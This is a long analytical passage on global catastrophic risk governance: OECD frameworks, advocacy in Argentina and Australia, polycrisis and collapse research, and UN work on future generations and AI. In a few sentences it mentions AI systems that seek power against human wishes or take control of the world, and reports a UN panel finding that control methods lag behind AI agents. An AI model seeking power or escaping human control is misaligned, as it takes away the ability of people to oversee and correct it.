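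The OECD offers a more general approach. Its members have a forum for discussing critical risks, which it defines as those with consequences of national significance. The OECD's 2024 *Framework on Management of Emerging Critical Risks* covers risks that cross borders, are highly uncertain and can spread through connected systems. It has seven steps. Governments identify and assess these risks, share what they know, and judge how well they could manage them. They then draw up recommendations, run exercises to check the gaps and the proposed remedies, and write adaptable plans. Finally, they bring the new risks into their ordinary risk management.

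The OECD's *Using Foresight to Anticipate Emerging Critical Risks* describes a method of planning for dangers that have no precedent. Analysts look for early signs of a new danger in sources such as patents and crowd forecasts, then work out how it might develop in several imagined futures. The method does not give officials a reliable probability, so they cannot use it to decide how a famine should rank against a flood.

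Another guide, the OECD's *Implementing the Framework on Management of Emerging Critical Risks*, has a scale for grading a government's progress. A country counts as "established" at a step when it has taken all of that step's measures and made them part of its overall risk management. To count as "leading", it must also use metrics to review them. The OECD tried the scale on Israel, Ireland, South Korea and the United States.

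Members welcomed the framework as a methodological tool, which commits them to very little. ORCG helps particular governments use it. In 2024 ORCG was writing a handbook on the framework, and in 2025 it sought $60,000 to $250,000 for its work with OECD delegations from Spain and Latin America. The money would pay for foresight workshops, ranked recommendations and simulation exercises.

This route has two weaknesses for food planning. Argentina and Brazil, the region's major food exporters, are only candidates for OECD membership. And ORCG's examples of emerging risks are new pandemics and advanced AI, whereas scientists have been publishing on nuclear winter since 1982. Nuclear winter could be left out of both the new framework, because it is too old to count as emerging, and the ordinary register, because it has never happened.

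Global Shield, which ORCG listed among its partners in 2024, is an international group that lobbies governments on global catastrophic risk as a whole. It takes an all-hazards approach, favoring measures that would help in many catastrophes, such as clear lines of authority and plans to maintain food and power supplies. The main legal model is a law that the US Congress passed in December 2022. It requires a periodic assessment of global catastrophic risks, a strategy for meeting people's basic needs in a catastrophe, and an exercise to test the strategy. ORCG published an article on the law in its first year. ORCG's *Latin America and the Management of Global Catastrophic Risks* describes efforts of this kind in the region as "still limited".

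### Australia's advocates

Australian groups have a richer government to persuade and have concentrated more on AI. The oldest, the Commission for the Human Future, took the broadest view. In 2020, under the former opposition leader John Hewson, it published a list of ten catastrophic threats, including climate change, food insecurity, nuclear weapons, pandemics and uncontrolled technology. It wanted governments to deal with all ten together. The list informed the public about the dangers but didn't set out a specific task for any ministry.

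Good Ancestors, a charity that works on long-term policy, makes narrower requests. It sends submissions to government and parliamentary inquiries and coordinates Australians for AI Safety, a campaign of researchers and other citizens. Before the 2025 federal election, the campaign asked for an AI safety institute and an AI Act with binding rules for developers.

In November 2025 the Australian government announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced systems and advise ministers and regulators, with work to begin in early 2026. In its national AI plan of December 2025, the government gave the institute A$29.9 million but dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails, choosing to rely mainly on existing laws. The institute can therefore warn about a dangerous system but cannot itself keep one off the market.

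It is uncertain how much the campaign influenced the outcome. Australia had signed an international declaration in Seoul in May 2024 that supported such institutes, so the advocates were partly asking the government to keep its word. ORCG had a much harder task in Argentina, where no minister had promised anything. The Australian result also included a budget and staff, which a mention in a risk register does not guarantee.

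### Does an entry matter without a budget?

A skeptic could argue that ORCG lost little in Argentina, because a paragraph in a plan does not itself provide food. The best-known evidence for this view comes from Britain, where pandemic influenza stood near the top of the national risk register for more than a decade before 2020. The official COVID-19 inquiry still found in 2024 that the country had been badly prepared, partly because it had planned for the wrong disease.

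Argentina's 2016 law created one fund for prevention and another for emergencies, and the government abolished the emergency fund by decree in 2024. The prevention fund still exists on paper, but the República Argentina plan sets no sum for it and asks officials to find other ways to finance local projects. One of the plan's goals for 2029 is a financial structure that would let the country evaluate the possibility of investing in risk reduction. With funding this uncertain even for earthquakes and floods, a section on nuclear winter would probably have brought no money.

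The drought commission is the best counterexample. It sent reports to the authorities as conditions worsened, its assessments supported national declarations of agricultural emergency in 2022 and 2023, and it helped validate a drought action plan. Its official status gave its specialists a regular way to reach the authorities. However, several of the agencies involved had been monitoring drought together since 2018, under a 2015 protocol. The commission may have worked well because the people, data and routines were already in place, whereas a chapter on sunlight reduction would have had none of these.

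The objection is also weaker for measures that cost little in advance. Much of what ORCG recommended for Argentina is administrative: a working group across ministries, a legal basis for rationing, a policy of keeping trade open and a plan for informing the public. Redirecting animal feed, which accounts for about half of the gain in the Argentine food study, depends more on rules and enforcement than on new equipment. Greenhouses, seed stocks and factory-made foods do require spending in advance, so for these a register entry without a budget would achieve very little.

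Donors might accept a low chance of success because the advocacy is cheap. With the famine in the worked example, cutting expected deaths by a tenth of one percent would save one life a year on average. If a campaign costing $85,000, the top of ORCG's Brazilian budget, had that effect for ten years, it would cost $8,500 per life, not counting what the government spent. But the estimate is no more reliable than the 1-in-1,000 chance behind it, and a campaign would save nobody if it only produced a manual that no one read. ORCG could improve its odds by asking the government to name a responsible agency and hold a practice exercise before asking for a chapter. An exercise would show within a day or two whether anyone in the government knew who could order farmers to stop feeding grain to cattle.

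## Systemic risk, polycrisis and collapse

Some researchers in Canada, Sweden, Germany and France study how trouble in one system people depend on, such as food supply or finance, spreads to others. Risk registers and most books about human extinction instead list hazards one at a time. These researchers' main ideas are systemic risk, polycrisis and collapse, none of which means the same as existential risk.

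### A failed harvest and a failed bank

Suppose oil grows scarcer and more expensive for several years. Farmers cut back on fertilizer, and companies with large debts struggle to repay them. Then a drought ruins the wheat harvest around the Black Sea, and a few weeks later a large bank fails. Other banks stop issuing letters of credit, the payment guarantees that exporters want before they load a ship. Several governments ban grain exports to keep bread cheap at home. Egypt, which imports much of its wheat, cannot find enough grain or borrow the money to buy it. Riots bring down its government, unrest closes the Suez Canal for a month, and the price of oil rises again.

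Systemic risk, in the scientific sense, is the risk that failures spread through connected parts and bring down the whole system. (The EU's AI Act uses the same term for a legal category.) The banks in this story carried this risk because one failure could freeze credit everywhere. The grain market did too, because each export ban raised prices and gave other governments a reason to impose their own. Both risks existed before the drought and did not depend on it.

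A polycrisis, by contrast, is already doing harm. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) defines a global polycrisis as a causal entanglement of crises in several global systems that significantly worsens humanity's prospects. Together, the bank failure, the hunger and the fall of the Egyptian government would qualify, since each makes the others worse. Two systems are technically enough, but Lawrence and colleagues think the concept is really useful only with three or more, when the interactions become hard to follow.

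Collapse is a possible outcome. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, suggest defining global collapse as a rapid change to a state in which the global system no longer meets most people's material needs. If trade and credit recovered after three years and 50 million deaths, the grain crisis would be a polycrisis but not a collapse. It would be a global catastrophe by the Oxford institute's standard of 10 million deaths, but not by the paper's rough marker of the death of a tenth of humanity. The crisis would be existential only if humanity died out or permanently lost most of its potential.

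A hazard-by-hazard list would include the drought and the banking crisis, but not the fact that expensive oil makes both more likely in the same year. Suppose each has a 5% chance of happening in any given year. If they were independent, both would strike in one year out of 400. But suppose oil is very expensive in one year out of ten, and in those years each crisis has a 32% chance of happening, compared with 2% in other years. Each still has a 5% chance overall, so a risk register would look the same, but both would strike in about one year out of 94.

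The harm also changes. Say that the harvest failure kills 200,000 people by itself, the financial crisis 100,000, and the two together 3 million, because hungry countries cannot borrow. With these made-up figures, the expected deaths are as follows:

| | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Each hazard counted separately | 15,000 |
| Combined harm counted, crises independent | 22,000 |
| Combined harm counted, crises share a cause | 44,000 |

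Officials could add "drought during a financial crisis" to the register as a separate entry. This works for combinations that someone has already thought of, but there are too many possible combinations to list them all. *What could go wrong?*, a review of catastrophe lists, describes a catalog of 153 possible crises that Tähtinen and colleagues compiled from 1,714 documents and 54 interviews. Those crises would form 11,628 pairs and more than half a million groups of three. Most of these would be irrelevant, but someone would have to find the ones that matter.

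### The Cascade Institute

The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon founded the Cascade Institute at Royal Roads University in Victoria, Canada. He had earlier written about "synchronous failure", in which several systems break down together. The French thinkers Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word "polycrisis" in the 1990s, but it became fashionable only after the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2023. By then people were using it very loosely, and the institute set out to give it a usable definition.

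Lawrence and colleagues propose a model in which a crisis needs both a stress and a trigger. Stresses, such as debt, inequality and warming, build up over years or decades. Triggers, such as a bankruptcy or an uprising, take days or months. They picture a system as a ball in a valley. Stresses make the valley shallower, so a trigger can knock the ball out more easily, and the crisis lasts until the ball settles. The ball may roll back or settle in a different valley, which could represent a stable but miserable society, such as one that is poor and repressive. If that society never changed, it would resemble the permanent dystopias in Bostrom's definition of existential risk.

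Crises can become linked in three ways, all of which appear in the grain story. Expensive oil is a common stress, because it weakens farms and indebted companies at once. The path from hunger to riots to the closure of the canal is a domino effect. The closure then raises the price of oil, which hurts the same farms and companies again in a feedback loop. The Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024) shows analysts how to diagram such links. A diagram of the grain crisis would show letters of credit linking finance to food. That might lead a central bank to guarantee them, a measure planners might overlook if they considered only drought.

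The diagrams show the direction of an effect but not its strength. *Global systemic stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025) describes the slow pressures in more detail, and the World Academy of Art and Science says it identifies 14 stresses across nine vital systems. Such a catalog helps analysts know where to look, but a finance minister could not use it to decide which stress to relieve first.

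Lawrence and colleagues believe that the world is in a polycrisis. They point to the aftermath of COVID-19, the war in Ukraine, unstable food and energy prices and extreme weather, but admit that it is unclear exactly how these are connected. Critics reply that crises have always overlapped. The Cascade group agrees that there were earlier cases, including the oil shocks of the 1970s and the financial crisis of 2008–09, when expensive food and political unrest accompanied bankruptcies. It considers the present polycrisis unprecedented because the world is more connected and its ecosystems are further from their old equilibrium.

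Their figures for connection are weaker evidence than they look. Merchandise trade rose twelvefold between 1980 and 2022 in current prices, but American consumer prices were about three and a half times as high in 2022 as in 1980, so the real increase was more like three- or fourfold. That is still a large change, but it does not show that crises now spread more often.

Other critics say that talk of a polycrisis hides the capitalist interests behind the world's troubles. This criticism applies more to some speeches at Davos than to the Cascade group, which blames "neoliberal" policies for opening markets while removing social and environmental safeguards.

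Lawrence and colleagues say that the Cuban missile crisis was not truly a crisis, because it created a risk of enormous harm without causing the harm. This is consistent with their definition, and it keeps politicians from calling everything a crisis. But someone who worries about extinction would count it among the most important events of the last century. A framework built around harm that has already happened gives near misses too little weight, unless its users also study the underlying risks.

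### Sweden and Germany

Several of the Cascade Institute's closest partners work in Potsdam, near Berlin. The institute runs a special issue of the journal *Global Sustainability* with two research institutes there. One is the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, whose director, Johan Rockström, co-wrote the 2024 paper and previously led the Stockholm Resilience Centre.

In 2009, Rockström and a large group of colleagues proposed planetary boundaries, which are limits for nine processes, including climate change, species loss and freshwater use. Within these limits, the Earth should stay roughly as stable as it has been since farming began. Rockström and Fatima Denton now count seven of the nine boundaries as crossed, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Conclusion*. Crossing a boundary raises the risk of large and possibly irreversible changes, but it does not mean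 that collapse will follow, and the framework includes no estimate of deaths.

The Stockholm center's other main idea is resilience, the ability of a system to absorb a shock and reorganize while still functioning. Ecologists have found that diversity helps. A forest with many species is likely to include some that can cope with a new pest, and a country with several staple crops is safer than one that depends on wheat alone. Focusing on resilience leads to different advice than ranking hazards does, because diversity can also help against dangers that nobody has predicted.

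Other Swedish researchers work much closer to the core of existential-risk research. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, has warned for years that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In 2017 he hosted a visiting program on existential risk that led to a joint paper on the long-term paths civilization might take, including whether survivors of a catastrophe would rebuild. The Mimir Center in Stockholm, part of the Institute for Futures Studies, also works on the long-term future. Anders Sandberg, a researcher there, spent many years at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Swedish researchers' approach to risk seems to depend more on their discipline than on their location. Ecologists and climate scientists tend to start with the Earth's systems, while philosophers and mathematicians are more likely to start with extinction.

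Heidelberg University approaches the subject through the humanities. In 2021 it opened a center for apocalyptic and post-apocalyptic studies, funded by the German research ministry and led by the literary scholar Robert Folger and the archaeologist Thomas Meier. Its fellows study how people have imagined and lived through the end of their own world. The Spanish conquest of the Americas, for example, destroyed whole societies while humanity survived. Such cases are useful evidence about what survivors keep and lose, but poor guides to how a collapse of global trade would unfold, because earlier societies did not depend on imports such as microchips.

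### Collapsologie in France

In 2015 the agronomist Pablo Servigne and the environmental consultant Raphaël Stevens published *Comment tout peut s'effondrer*, later translated as *How Everything Can Collapse*. They half-jokingly named the study of industrial civilization's collapse *collapsologie*. They argue that industrial society is running up against energy and ecological limits, is too committed to its present technologies to change course, and is so tightly connected that a failure in finance or supply could spread everywhere.

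Their definition of collapse comes from Yves Cochet, a former French environment minister who has led the Institut Momentum, a Paris think tank on life after industrial growth. Cochet calls collapse a process after which legally regulated services no longer provide most people with basic needs, such as water, food and energy, at a reasonable cost. In 2017 he wrote in the newspaper *Libération* that he expected the world as we know it to end between 2020 and 2030, followed by a decade of survival and the start of a renaissance in the 2040s. Because this forecast includes a recovery, Bostrom would class the collapse as endurable, however many people died.

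Critics complain that nobody could prove *collapsologie* wrong. Servigne and Stevens give no date for the collapse and ask readers to use intuition as well as reason, so every crisis can count as a sign and every calm year as a delay. Servigne and Stevens reply that their evidence comes from ordinary science, and that complex systems can tip without warning, which would make an exact date dishonest. This defense works for particular claims about oil, soils or the climate, which researchers can test, but less well for the disputed claim that these problems will combine into a general collapse. Cochet made his prediction easier to test by naming a decade. As of late 2026, regulated services still supply most French people with food, water and energy.

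The other main complaint is fatalism. Catherine and Raphaël Larrère, a philosopher and an agronomist, argued in *Le pire n'est pas certain* (2020) that treating collapse as certain leaves little room for politics. The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz had objected in 2018 that fossil-fuel capitalism was thriving, and that this was the real tragedy. If he is right, the system will do more damage while people wait for it to fail on its own.

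Servigne and his co-authors reply that accepting the loss of the present way of life frees people to act, and they put much of their hope in mutual aid and local food. But local preparation has limits. Palmerston North could not feed itself from its own lawns and parks, and any city would also need outside farmland, fuel and some working government. These are easier to protect before a collapse than to rebuild after one. The core shares the collapsologists' interest in worst cases but not their acceptance of loss, because its work assumes that people can still prevent those cases.

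### Fifteen neglected issues

Experts who think in terms of systems can still rank risks. In a horizon scan, specialists look for important developments that others have missed. Giuseppe Dal Prá of the Odyssean Institute, a think tank, and William Sutherland of Cambridge led a scan of global catastrophic risks in 2024. The journal *One Earth* published it in 2026. Dal Prá and Sutherland asked 32 scientists to submit issues that seemed to receive too little attention, according to *What could go wrong?*, whose author took part. The scientists proposed 96 and narrowed them to the 15 that most of them judged important.

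Cremades (2026), a co-author at the University of Leeds, puts the threshold for a global catastrophe at roughly the death of a quarter of humanity, or severe disruption of systems that everyone depends on. The scan was looking for contributors to such events. The 15 issues, in rank order, are:

| Rank | Issue | Why it worried the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI in nuclear weapons systems | Faster decisions with less human oversight |
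| 2 | Weak state capacity | Debt and distrust leave governments unable to respond |
| 3 | Cascading food-system failures | Shortages spread into economic and health crises |
| 4 | Climate displacement | Migration interacts with conflict and hunger |
| 5 | Unclear future of the ocean carbon sink | Oceans may absorb less carbon dioxide and heat |
| 6 | Declining ability to work out what is true | Societies struggle to coordinate |
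| 7 | Stronger surveillance states | Citizens have less power to respond in a crisis |
| 8 | AI in bioengineering arms races | More people could help develop biological weapons |
| 9 | Collapse of truth in the age of AI | People doubt real warnings |
| 10 | Collisions in Earth's orbit | Debris could disable vital satellites |
| 11 | Destruction of key trade hubs | Export bans and conflict follow |
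| 12 | Radicalization from ecological damage | Authoritarian politics makes repair harder |
| 13 | Large-scale heat stress | Dangerous heat spreads across much of the tropics |
| 14 | Autonomous weapons with too little oversight | Countries could escalate by accident |
| 15 | Termination shock | Rapid warming if solar geoengineering suddenly stops |

By Cremades' count, five of the 15 issues center on AI and six on climate change. The five apparently include surveillance, which relies on facial recognition among other tools. None is about an AI system that seeks power against human wishes, the problem that 80,000 Hours ranks first. The panel was more worried about what governments, armies and propagandists would do with AI. But it was asked to find neglected issues, so some members may have left out loss of control because it is already well known. The scan is therefore weak evidence that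 the panel considers loss of control unlikely.

The order is also less informative than the selection. Issues 6 and 9 overlap heavily, as do 3 and 11, and merging them would have made room for two more. Cremades notes that several issues have since made the news, including record heat and the closure of shipping chokepoints. This suggests the panel chose well, although it made no dated forecasts that anyone could score.

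The 30 authors work on four continents, but a panel led partly from Cambridge does not offer an independent view from outside the core. The Odyssean Institute also describes its work on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the core's researchers and donors meet. It first tried its method for combining experts, models and public deliberation on AI, and organized a citizens' assembly in Britain that was due to end in November 2026.

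### Joining the two fields

Most of Arnscheidt's co-authors worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so people in the core of the field are also interested in systems. As early as 2018, *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, by Avin, Wintle and colleagues, sorted disasters by the critical systems they damage, how they spread and why people fail to prevent them. Arnscheidt and colleagues want to connect research on worst cases with research on how risk arises in the global system. Jehn and colleagues recommend something similar in their survey of the field.

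The framework has four parts. A hazard is the immediate cause of harm, such as a war or a virus. Vulnerability determines how much damage the hazard can do, and amplification is the process by which the damage grows beyond the direct impact. In March 2021, for example, a container ship stuck in the Suez Canal cost billions of dollars in lost trade. The fourth part, latent risk, stays dormant until conditions change. Spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet creates such a risk, because temperatures would jump if the spraying stopped.

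Connections protect against small shocks but make large ones worse. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow the image of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Trade would likewise help feed people in a nuclear winter if it continued, but countries that rely on imports such as diesel would be in trouble if it stopped. It is therefore sensible for countries to keep trading while also preparing for trade to stop.

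### Can it set priorities?

Someone who ranks problems as 80,000 Hours does could object that the polycrisis literature rarely distinguishes between disasters that humanity would recover from and those it would not. Lawrence and colleagues deliberately leave their threshold for harm open, and their main examples, such as the 2008–09 financial crisis, were far from permanent. A donor who cares mostly about future generations needs to know which crises could be permanent.

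Latent risk is the best explanation so far of how a disaster could lead to extinction without making the Earth uninhabitable. Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest that survivors of a collapse might be unable to industrialize again because earlier generations had burned the easily reached coal and oil. Small, scattered groups might also fall below the number of people they need to cooperate, and die out. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, likewise finds that a disaster would have difficulty killing everyone directly, and is more concerned about failures of critical systems that leave people vulnerable to the next disaster. But Arnscheidt and colleagues admit that any reasoning about life after a collapse is speculative, and they do not estimate how often recovery would fail.

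Ranking hazards is the other difficulty. Defenders of systemic approaches argue that separate probabilities give false precision when hazards have common causes, as in the grain example. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) make this case for warming, which could worsen inequality, misinformation and conflict over dwindling carbon budgets. If warming mainly made other catastrophes more likely, Ord's estimate of one in 1,000 for climate change would leave out much of its importance. The core has a partial reply in *The Precipice*, where Ord discusses "risk factors", such as a war between great powers, that raise existential risk without being its direct cause. A ranking can include these if someone estimates how much risk each one adds.

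No one has convincingly made such estimates for most of the stresses on Cascade's list, and without them it is easy to recommend fixing everything. State capacity, for example, came second in the horizon scan, and ORCG's experience in Argentina, where a reorganized government dropped its chapter on sunlight reduction, suggests that it deserves to rank high. But whole civil services already work on it, so a donor with a million dollars could probably do more by paying for one food exercise.

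The strongest disagreement is about AI. If a powerful system could take control of even a well-fed, well-governed world, stronger food and financial systems would do little about the danger the core puts first. But if rivalry between countries and weak regulation would lead companies to build such a system too early, easing that rivalry and strengthening regulation would be part of AI safety.

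## Future generations and global governance at the United Nations

Easing rivalry between countries is a job for diplomats, and nearly every government takes part in the United Nations. Two small organizations, the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm and the Simon Institute in Geneva, have tried to improve how governments cooperate on global dangers. Since 2021, ideas from existential-risk research have entered UN documents, mostly alongside references to duties to future generations. Governments then negotiated the wording, so the drafts show which of these ideas they were willing to accept.

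### A duty with no ranking

The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) defines future generations as all those "that do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet". In it, governments resolve to safeguard these people's needs and interests. In UN texts, the duty to future generations means that people alive today must consider and protect later people's interests. Longtermism is the stronger view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Someone can accept the duty and still think that ending poverty matters more than improving the long-run future.

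Suppose a government could spend $1 billion now to reseal a nuclear waste store that would otherwise start leaking in 2500 and eventually kill a million people. If health programs in poor countries can save a life for $5,000, the same money could save 200,000 people today. The Declaration covers the million future victims, since its definition of future generations has no end date. But governments gave them no particular weight and promised in the same text to meet "the demands of the present", so a minister could choose either project. Economists in a finance ministry might also discount future benefits by 3% a year, which the Declaration does not forbid. A death today would then count about 1.2 million times as much as a death in 2500, so the million future deaths together would count for less than one death today.

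A longtermist would normally refuse to discount future lives and would prefer the waste store to the health programs, but she might fund work to prevent human extinction instead. If $1 billion could cut the chance of extinction by one in a million, and ten trillion people might live in the future if humanity survives, that spending would save ten million lives in expectation.

The UN's version of the duty also has a gap when it comes to extinction. If humanity died out in 2500, there would be no later generations whose interests could suffer. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had already come closer to the core's concern in 1997, when it declared that present generations should strive for the "perpetuation of humankind". In *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, written for effective altruists, finm and ab (2021) found no sign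 that this declaration had changed anything.

UN officials have usually considered a nearer future. In 2021 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a special envoy for future generations to represent people expected to be born over the coming century, a group that would not have included anyone saved by resealing the waste store.

### The Global Challenges Foundation

László Szombatfalvy, a Hungarian-born Swedish investor, set up the Global Challenges Foundation in 2012. He believed that the largest global risks persist because each state looks after itself and international bodies lack the power to deal with problems that cross borders. If he was right, better forecasts of warming or nuclear winter will do little good until someone has the authority to act on them.

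The foundation publishes annual reports in which specialists explain the main global risks and how they are governed. Researchers in Oxford wrote the 2016 edition, so the foundation was drawing on British research early on. They defined a global catastrophe as one that kills at least a tenth of humanity, a threshold many researchers now use. Sundaram and Mani (2025) point out in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* that neither COVID-19 nor the 1918 influenza pandemic meets this threshold. The 1918 pandemic killed at most 5.4% of the world's population.

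In 2016 the foundation also offered $5 million in a competition for new models of global governance. It received 2,702 entries, and three winners shared $1.8 million in 2018. One winning team, which included the economist Augusto Lopez-Claros, proposed rewriting the UN Charter to give the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, some power to make binding law, but the Charter has not changed since.

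This outcome points to a weakness in Szombatfalvy's theory. International bodies are often weak because governments want them to be, and a better design gives a nuclear power no new reason to surrender its veto in the Security Council. The theory works better for dangers from which no state gains, most clearly asteroids. Following recommendations made at the UN in 2013, astronomers and space agencies set up a warning network and a group to plan missions, without any state having to give up power. Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in late December 2024, and within weeks its estimated chance of hitting the Earth rose above 1%. The network alerted governments and coordinated observations, and by April 2025 these had ruled out an impact.

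### The Simon Institute

Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer started an effective altruism group in Geneva in 2015 and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance there in 2021. They named the institute after Herbert Simon, who studied how people make decisions with limited time and information.

In *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)*, the institute's founders, Stauffer and Seifert (2021), argue that civilization can flourish in the long run only if humanity avoids global catastrophes, and that governments and international organizations have the most influence over whether it does. They therefore expect officials who reason better about rare, extreme risks to produce better institutions and agendas. They planned to train officials, introduce them to researchers and study how policymaking works. They did not intend to recommend policies or run campaigns.

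The institute's founders chose Geneva because almost every government has diplomats there, and because longtermist groups had until then worked mainly on national policy in the United States and Britain. ORCG, by contrast, tries to persuade one Latin American government and hopes that others will copy it. The founders put "longterm" in the institute's name partly to avoid drifting toward other goals. They avoided the effective altruism label because they thought it could harm their reputation or make their work look political.

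In a review of its first year, the Simon Institute counted 18 events and 504 attendees. It arranged a dinner for Oxford biosecurity researchers and senior diplomats during a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention, and ran a workshop with Cambridge's existential-risk center. The institute could clearly bring people together, but these figures are little evidence of whether its work changed any government's decisions.

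The institute's staff reported that talk of existential risk put off many officials, who wanted to discuss progress. Others found the proposed solutions too techno-utopian to be compatible with living within the planet's limits. Some asked why they should worry about unlikely events when so much already happening seemed dangerous. The institute attributed this last reaction to a poor grasp of how risks are distributed, but an official who understands the odds could still choose to spend a small budget on current emergencies first.

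The Simon Institute planned to work on existential risk in general until at least 2025, partly to avoid looking partisan. However, it narrowed its focus to AI in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. Since then it has followed the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, and advised on the design of the UN's AI panel and AI governance dialogue, which both began their public work in 2026.

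Its staff call their current work frontier-AI diplomacy. They brief diplomats in New York and Geneva on the most capable AI, demonstrate what these systems can do and put negotiators in touch with technical researchers. They warn about rogue AI and a loss of human control, but they also discuss bias, misinformation and what AI could do for poor countries. This message is much broader than the one that put officials off in 2021.

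### How existential risk entered UN documents

Before 2021 the UN seldom discussed existential risk as a category. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, found 97 mentions of such risks in documents from the UN's digital library, 67 of them about nuclear war. The count depends on wording, so it misses much relevant work, such as the asteroid network and the World Health Organization's rules on pandemics. It is better evidence that UN officials did not group these dangers together than that they neglected each one.

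In September 2021 Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, a list of proposals that member states had requested for the UN's 75th anniversary. According to the Simon Institute, Toby Ord and staff from two other existential-risk organizations had helped introduce the concept of existential risk through their contacts in Guterres's office. The UN's use of the term is therefore weak evidence that governments independently shared the core's concerns.

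Besides the envoy, Guterres proposed a declaration on future generations and an emergency platform for responding to worldwide crises. He also wanted the Trusteeship Council, which used to supervise territories on their way to independence and has been inactive since 1994, to become a forum acting on behalf of future generations. The proposals were non-binding advice to governments. In their summary, finm and ab welcomed them but warned that ambitious talk in international diplomacy usually leads to little. They also objected to the description of large-scale disinformation as an existential risk in Guterres's report.

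In 2023 the Simon Institute wrote what Digital Watch calls the first UN report on existential risk and rapid technological change. The report explained the main dangers from AI and possible ways to govern them, and contributed to a review of the Sendai Framework, a voluntary agreement on reducing disasters. The institute and the UN's disaster-risk office also wrote a briefing note on hazards that could escalate. The office had commissioned Sundaram and Mani's review as background for that note, but the review did not come out until 2025.

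Sundaram and Mani, who work at Cambridge's center, report that governments manage these dangers one hazard at a time and rarely plan for catastrophic versions of them. The Biological Weapons Convention is a binding treaty that prohibits countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no system for checking that they comply. In 2022 Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of violating it, and the Security Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation, largely for lack of evidence.

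The 2023 study and the 2025 review contain expert advice, which diplomats did not have to negotiate line by line. This probably helps explain why both discuss human extinction so freely.

### What governments signed in 2024

World leaders adopted the *Pact for the Future* in New York in September 2024, with the Declaration on Future Generations as an annex. The *Pact* warns in its opening of "rising catastrophic and existential risks", but soon afterwards calls poverty the greatest global challenge. Negotiators kept the term used by existential-risk researchers in Britain and the United States, but not their ranking of these risks above other problems. The Declaration does not contain the words "existential" or "catastrophic".

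The first four rows of the table compare the Declaration with the United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), which diplomats circulated in March. The last row compares the Pact with a late draft quoted in Norbert Häring's blog post *UN Secretary-General is asking for authority to call a global emergency*.

| | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Special envoy | Encourage the Secretary-General to appoint one | Take note of his proposal |
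| Status of future people | Needs, interests and rights | Needs and interests |
| Review | An annual forum or high-level meeting, with a review perhaps every five years | One high-level meeting, in the session that opens in 2028 |
| Reporting | A report every year | One report, for that meeting |
| Emergency platform | Ask for protocols for convening one | Consider ways to improve the response to global shocks |

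The contrast is a little unfair to the negotiators, because the March draft let governments choose among options for the envoy, review and reporting, though they chose a weak version of each.

The proposal for an emergency platform was cut back the most. Kosolapova, an adviser at the International Institute for Sustainable Development, describes the platform as a set of protocols that the UN could activate in a crisis. It was never meant to be a standing body. Critics feared that it would give the Secretary-General the power to declare a global emergency. The remaining wording, in the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, limits any improvement to what can be done "within existing authorities". UN officials formed a task team and wrote a short paper in the first half of 2025, then planned to consult governments.

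The Pact is not legally binding, as the United Nations University's *Coming soon* notes. Its firmest commitments concern the UN's own procedures. The Secretary-General must report on the Declaration, and the General Assembly must meet to review it.

Even the envoy has not been appointed. In October 2024 a senior UN official said that Guterres would make the appointment within weeks, and the following March Guterres said he would do so later in 2025, as Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2025) reported. But in June 2025 the UN's budget committee declined to fund the post, according to Tilbury's *Future Generations in Global Governance* (2026). The United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)*, an official progress page, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of reforms and a shortage of money. Guterres's term runs until the end of 2026, so the decision will probably fall to his successor.

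*A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, from the School of International Futures, suggests paying for the post with philanthropic money. This would bypass the budget committee but give donors influence over the person meant to speak for future generations. Meanwhile, the UN has started to organize a network of officials responsible for long-term thinking in its agencies. Jamaica and the Netherlands lead a group of governments that supports the Declaration.

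The European Commission has moved faster, adopting a strategy on intergenerational fairness in March 2026 as its contribution to the Pact. Its officials will check major proposals for their effects on young people and develop an index of inequality between generations. The strategy also covers housing, jobs and inheritance taxes. Most of this would help people who are already alive. Ord had advised the UN that "future generations" does not just mean the young, but politicians have a reason to blur the two, since young people can vote and answer consultations.

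### AI in Geneva

The UN has set up more institutions for AI than for future generations. In the Global Digital Compact, the Pact's other annex, governments agreed to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity (UN News, 2026). Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

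The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. The panel warned that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. But the co-chairs recommended no policies, because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence. Governments therefore have to decide for themselves how much to do before the evidence is clear.

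The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva on 6–7 July, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In the consultations beforehand, only governments ranked capacity-building (developing the skills, computing power and institutions that countries need to use and govern AI) first, while most other groups put safety first.

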